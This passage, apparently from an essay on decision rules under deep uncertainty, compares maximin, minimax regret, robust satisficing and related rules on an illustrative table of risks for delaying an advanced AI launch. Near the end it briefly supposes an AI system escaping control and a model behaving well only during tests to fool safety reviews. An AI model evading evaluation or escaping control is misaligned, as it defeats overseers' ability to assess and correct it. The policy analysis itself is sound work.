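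Anderson and Zachary add that a scenario in which every option turns out badly shouldn't determine the choice if the options barely differ there. Suppose the risks in the scenario where safety work barely helps were 40, 39 and 38.9 percent. Under maximin the regulator would still wait twenty years rather than two, which would lower the risk in that scenario by a tenth of a percentage point but raise it by 8 and 7 points in the others. Under minimax regret she would wait two years. Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. Minimising the largest regret gave a slightly lower average cost than minimising the largest cost, 0.329 against 0.343, but random problems aren't much like decisions about AI.

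### An option nobody wants

Suppose someone proposes a fourth option, such as seizing the world's AI chips by force. It carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe in each of the first two scenarios and a 28 percent risk in the scenario where safety work barely helps. Only someone at least 95 percent sure that safety work barely helps could sensibly choose it.

But the seizure's 28 percent is now the lowest risk in the high-danger scenario, so the two-year delay's largest regret rises from 8 to 10. The twenty-year delay's largest regret comes from the low-danger scenario and is still 9, so minimax regret now favours twenty years. The choice changes even though the risks of both delays are the same as before and the regulator still rejects the seizure, whose largest regret is 49. Any proposal with a risk below 29 percent in the high-danger scenario would also raise the two-year delay's largest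 regret above 9, however high its risk in other scenarios.

The original result also depended on a rejected option. If we remove "launch now", the lowest risk in the low-danger scenario rises from 1 to 2 percent, so the regret of the twenty-year delay in that scenario falls from 9 to 8, and the two delays tie.

This matters because companies, rival governments and campaigners also propose options to the regulator, and some of them will understand her decision rule. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option with the lowest cost in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if somebody adds another option with suitable costs. In the AI table, no added option could make the regulator launch now, because no option can have a risk below zero. But an added option can still switch her between waiting two years and waiting twenty. Their concern is practical because Britain's National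 Grid uses minimax regret to decide each year which electricity network projects to start.

Comparing each option with the median instead of the best makes manipulation harder, but in the AI table the proposed seizure still turns a clear win for the two-year delay into a tie. Anderson and Zachary show that no regret-based rule can fully avoid the problem unless it gives the same answers as minimising expected cost under some fixed set of probabilities. A regulator who chose a regret-based rule because she had no probabilities therefore can't remove this weakness without bringing them back.

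Minimax regret can also make a regulator's safety margin depend, oddly, on whether she considers requirements separately or together. Suppose a safety requirement costs 3 units if AI is harmless and saves 4 if it is dangerous. Considering it alone, she would adopt it, because her largest regret is 3 with it and 4 without it. She would adopt a second, identical requirement for the same reason. But if she considers the two together, her largest regret is 6 with both, 4 with just one and 8 with neither, so she would adopt only one.

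The choice of scenarios matters even more. If the regulator is choosing only the length of a delay, Anderson and Zachary's result implies that, under fairly general conditions, at most two scenarios determine the answer, however many she lists. She has replaced made-up probabilities with made-up scenarios. Maximin also depends on which scenarios she lists. If she adds one in which delay helps a careless rival, with risks of 10, 25 and 40 percent for the three options, maximin favours two years instead of twenty.

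### Dividing computing power by regret

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses minimax regret to decide how an AI company should divide its computing power. He supposes that a company normally puts 50 percent into research on more capable models, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. In the main example, this division leads to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, as in his earlier paper. A regulator must set new shares before she knows how well safety research works. Her choice may reduce services to customers during the dangerous period by no more than 11.5 percent, and may delay no advance by more than a year.

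Gan considers 13 possibilities, such as safety research being more or less productive, or its lessons partly failing to apply to stronger models. For each possibility, he finds the best shares a fully informed regulator could have chosen. He then looks for the one set of shares that minimizes the largest excess risk, across all 13 possibilities, over those informed choices.

If customers can use all the computing power that becomes free once capability research ends, capability research should stay at 50 percent and safety should rise to 14.5 percent, with the increase taken from customers' share. The largest regret is then 5.9 percentage points. If customers can't use more than their normal share, capability research should fall to 41 percent and safety should get 14 percent, which makes the largest regret 4.9 points.

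Almost all the regret comes from the possibility that safety research also makes models more capable. Better models then reach customers sooner, so an informed regulator could put more computing power into safety without exceeding the limit on lost services. In the ten cases without this side effect, the regret at this budget is at most 0.15 points. Whether safety research works well or badly, the best policy is to do about as much of it as the budget allows.

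This doesn't mean the policy is safe. In the main example, the chosen shares leave a 58 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance rises to 97 percent if safety research is only a quarter as productive, and to 99 percent if the danger continues at full strength after the most capable model arrives. Regret is zero in both of these cases when customers can use all the free computing power, because an informed regulator limited to fixed shares and the same budget could have done no better.

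Gan warns that differences in probability also shrink when every option is close to certain disaster. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, the chosen shares lower the risk only from 97.9 to 96.8 percent, but they raise the chance of survival by more than half, from 2.1 to 3.3 percent. Measuring regret by the underlying hazard could therefore change the ranking. Because the figures are again illustrative, the study is more useful for identifying what to learn than for setting the shares. Knowing in advance whether safety research also advances capability would remove the worst regret, but knowing whether safety research is weak would leave it at 5.9 points.

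### Good enough in as many scenarios as possible

A regulator who wants to know whether a risk is acceptable, and not just close to the best available, could use robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed a computer method for doing this. In one study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, researchers tested carbon taxes and technology subsidies against 1,611 combinations of assumptions to find policies that did reasonably well across them.

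Mogensen and Thorstad defend the idea by comparing it with elections. An older rule, proposed by Martin Starr, is to choose the option that is best on the largest share of all possible probability assignments. In the AI table, the two-year delay is best on 72 percent of them, the twenty-year delay on 27 percent, and launching now on 1 percent. This rule resembles an election in which each voter picks one candidate, so similar candidates can split the vote. If the regulator lists three slightly different versions of the two-year delay, each might be best on 24 percent of the assignments. The twenty-year delay would then win, even though it is no better than before.

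Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. If the standard for approval is fixed, similar options no longer take votes from each other, so the proposed seizure of chips can't affect the comparison between the two delays.

RAND's researchers usually call an option satisfactory if its regret is small, and Mogensen and Thorstad think this is a mistake. If the limit is a regret of 8 points, the two-year delay meets it in all three scenarios and the twenty-year delay in two. Once the seizure is added as an option, the two-year delay also meets the limit in only two scenarios, so the delays tie. Mogensen and Thorstad also argue that a catastrophe isn't just an outcome much worse than the best available. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable, it would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. Gan's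 cases of 97 and 99 percent risk support their point, because a fixed limit would show that none of the affordable policies in those cases was acceptable.

A fixed limit also has problems. With a limit of 10 percent, the regulator should wait two years, and with 30 percent she should wait twenty. At 20 percent the two delays tie. At 1 percent she should launch now, because launching now is the only option that meets the limit in any scenario. So the strictest of these limits leads to the option with the highest possible risk. The rule also treats all failures to meet the limit as equal. With a 10 percent limit, a risk of 11 percent counts the same as a risk of 90 percent.

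Counting scenarios may also introduce a hidden probability, because it works much like assuming the scenarios are equally likely, which is the kind of assumption the rule was supposed to avoid. If one plan is safe enough only in the first scenario and another only in the second, they tie. But if the regulator describes the first scenario as two scenarios, the first plan wins.

Mogensen and Thorstad think the regulator may be able to answer this objection when she counts sets of probabilities. If the evidence supports no single set, the members of the committee aren't rival guesses at a correct answer, and the share of members who approve isn't a probability. They find the objection harder to answer when she counts scenarios, because exactly one scenario will turn out to be true. They also admit that some other voting method might work better than approval voting. Their defence therefore establishes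 that satisficing is better than Starr's rule, but not that it is the right rule for long-term policy.

### Maximin safety

Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, propose keeping as far as possible from the worst available option in each scenario. They illustrate this with hunters running from a bear, where a hunter only needs to outrun one of the others.

In the AI table, the highest risks in the three scenarios are 10, 40 and 40 percent. The two-year delay's risks are 8, 35 and 2 percentage points lower, so its smallest lead is 2 points. Each of the other options has the highest risk, or ties for it, in at least one scenario, so its smallest lead is zero. Maximin safety therefore favours the two-year delay.

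Adding an inferior option can change that. Suppose a government proposes a twenty-year delay with an exemption for secret military projects, which has risks of 15, 15 and 35 percent in the three scenarios. This is worse than the ordinary twenty-year delay in every scenario. But with it on the list, the ordinary delay is never the worst option, and its smallest lead rises to 5 points, so it becomes the choice. Adding this option doesn't change the choice under minimax regret, because it doesn't lower the best available risk in any scenario.

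Gulko and Leung regard this sensitivity to the other available options as a strength, because people behave this way. In an experiment they describe, 36 percent of people chose a good pen over $6 in cash. Among other people who were also offered an ugly pen, 46 percent chose the good one. The rule may suit a competition in which only the worst performer loses, but it is a poor way to set a safety margin against extinction, because being safer than a worse policy doesn't help if extinction happens anyway.

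### Deaths during the delay

The table counts only catastrophes. On the present-people view, the regulator should also count people who die during the delay. If the deaths in 16 months of delay count as much as one percentage point of extinction risk, they add at most about 1.5 points to each figure for a two-year delay and about 15 for a twenty-year delay.

| Option | Low danger | High danger, safety work pays | High danger, safety work barely pays |
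|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Two-year delay | 3.5 | 6.5 | 39.5 |
| Twenty-year delay | 25 | 27 | 45 |

The twenty-year delay is now worse than the two-year delay in every scenario. The maximin choice changes to the two-year delay, which beats launching immediately by only half a point. The two-year delay is still the minimax regret choice, but by a much larger margin. Its largest regret is 2.5, compared with 24 for the twenty-year delay and 33.5 for launching immediately.

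Those additions assume that a successful launch would end all death. If it would prevent less than about 59 percent of deaths, maximin again favours a twenty-year delay. The additions also hardly matter for a regulator who counts future generations equally, because if 10<sup>17</sup> people could still be born, one percentage point of extinction risk is an expected loss of 10<sup>15</sup> lives, while about 1.2 billion people would die during a twenty-year delay.

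Changing whose losses count can move the answer under maximin by eighteen years, but in this table the answer under minimax regret is two years either way.

A regulator unsure about the moral question could treat each moral view as another set of scenarios. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) does something similar for greenhouse gases. It combines uncertainty about which climate model is right with a range of discount rates, chosen partly because people disagree about how much weight future generations should get. Minimising the largest regret across all combinations points to a fairly low discount rate of 2 percent a year.

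Comparing regrets is harder for extinction, because regrets under different moral views need a common unit. If the unit is lives lost, regrets under the view that counts 10<sup>17</sup> future people are so large that they almost entirely determine the choice. If the regulator instead scales the views so that extinction is equally bad on both, she has already decided how much influence each view should have.

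### Keeping options open

A table like this can also help people find options that aren't in it. In an example from BSPS's *INSTITUTIONAL DECISION-MAKING HEURISTICS*, planners test flood defences against many possible futures and use the results to think of new designs for the wall. In the AI table, a two-year delay does well in the first two scenarios and poorly in the third, which suggests a new option. The regulator could wait two years, find out which scenario she is in, and extend the delay only if safety work is barely reducing the risk.

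If she learns by then which scenario is true, the risks of this plan are 2, 5 and 30 percent. It is at least as good as either fixed delay in every scenario. Its largest regret is 1 point, its largest risk is no higher than the twenty-year delay's, and it meets both the 10 and the 30 percent limits in as many scenarios as any other option. Most of the disagreement between the rules therefore disappears, and only someone almost certain that the danger is low would still launch now.

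Anderson and Zachary warn that a table of one-off choices leaves out how a decision opens or closes later ones. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an older measure of robustness that accounts for this, from the operations researcher Jonathan Rosenhead and his colleagues. It scores a first decision by the share of acceptable long-run outcomes that it keeps available. A short delay usually scores well because the regulator can still launch afterwards, whereas if she launches now, she may be unable to recall a system that escapes control. But delay also closes off some outcomes, since some people die waiting and a careful developer can lose its lead.

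The value of waiting for information also depends on how accurate the information is. Suppose the three scenarios are equally likely and the review after two years has the same error rate in each. The flexible plan then has a lower expected risk than a fixed two-year delay as long as the error rate is below 35 percent. A model that behaves well only during tests could easily raise the error rate above that.

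The regulator must also be able to act on what she learns. A two-year pause that lawmakers can extend and a twenty-year pause that they can end early allow the same decisions, but if lawmakers can't agree, the first ends after two years and the second lasts the full twenty. If deadlock is likely, choosing between them is almost the same as the original choice between two fixed delays. When only catastrophes count, maximin favours the pause that continues by default and minimax regret favours the one that expires.
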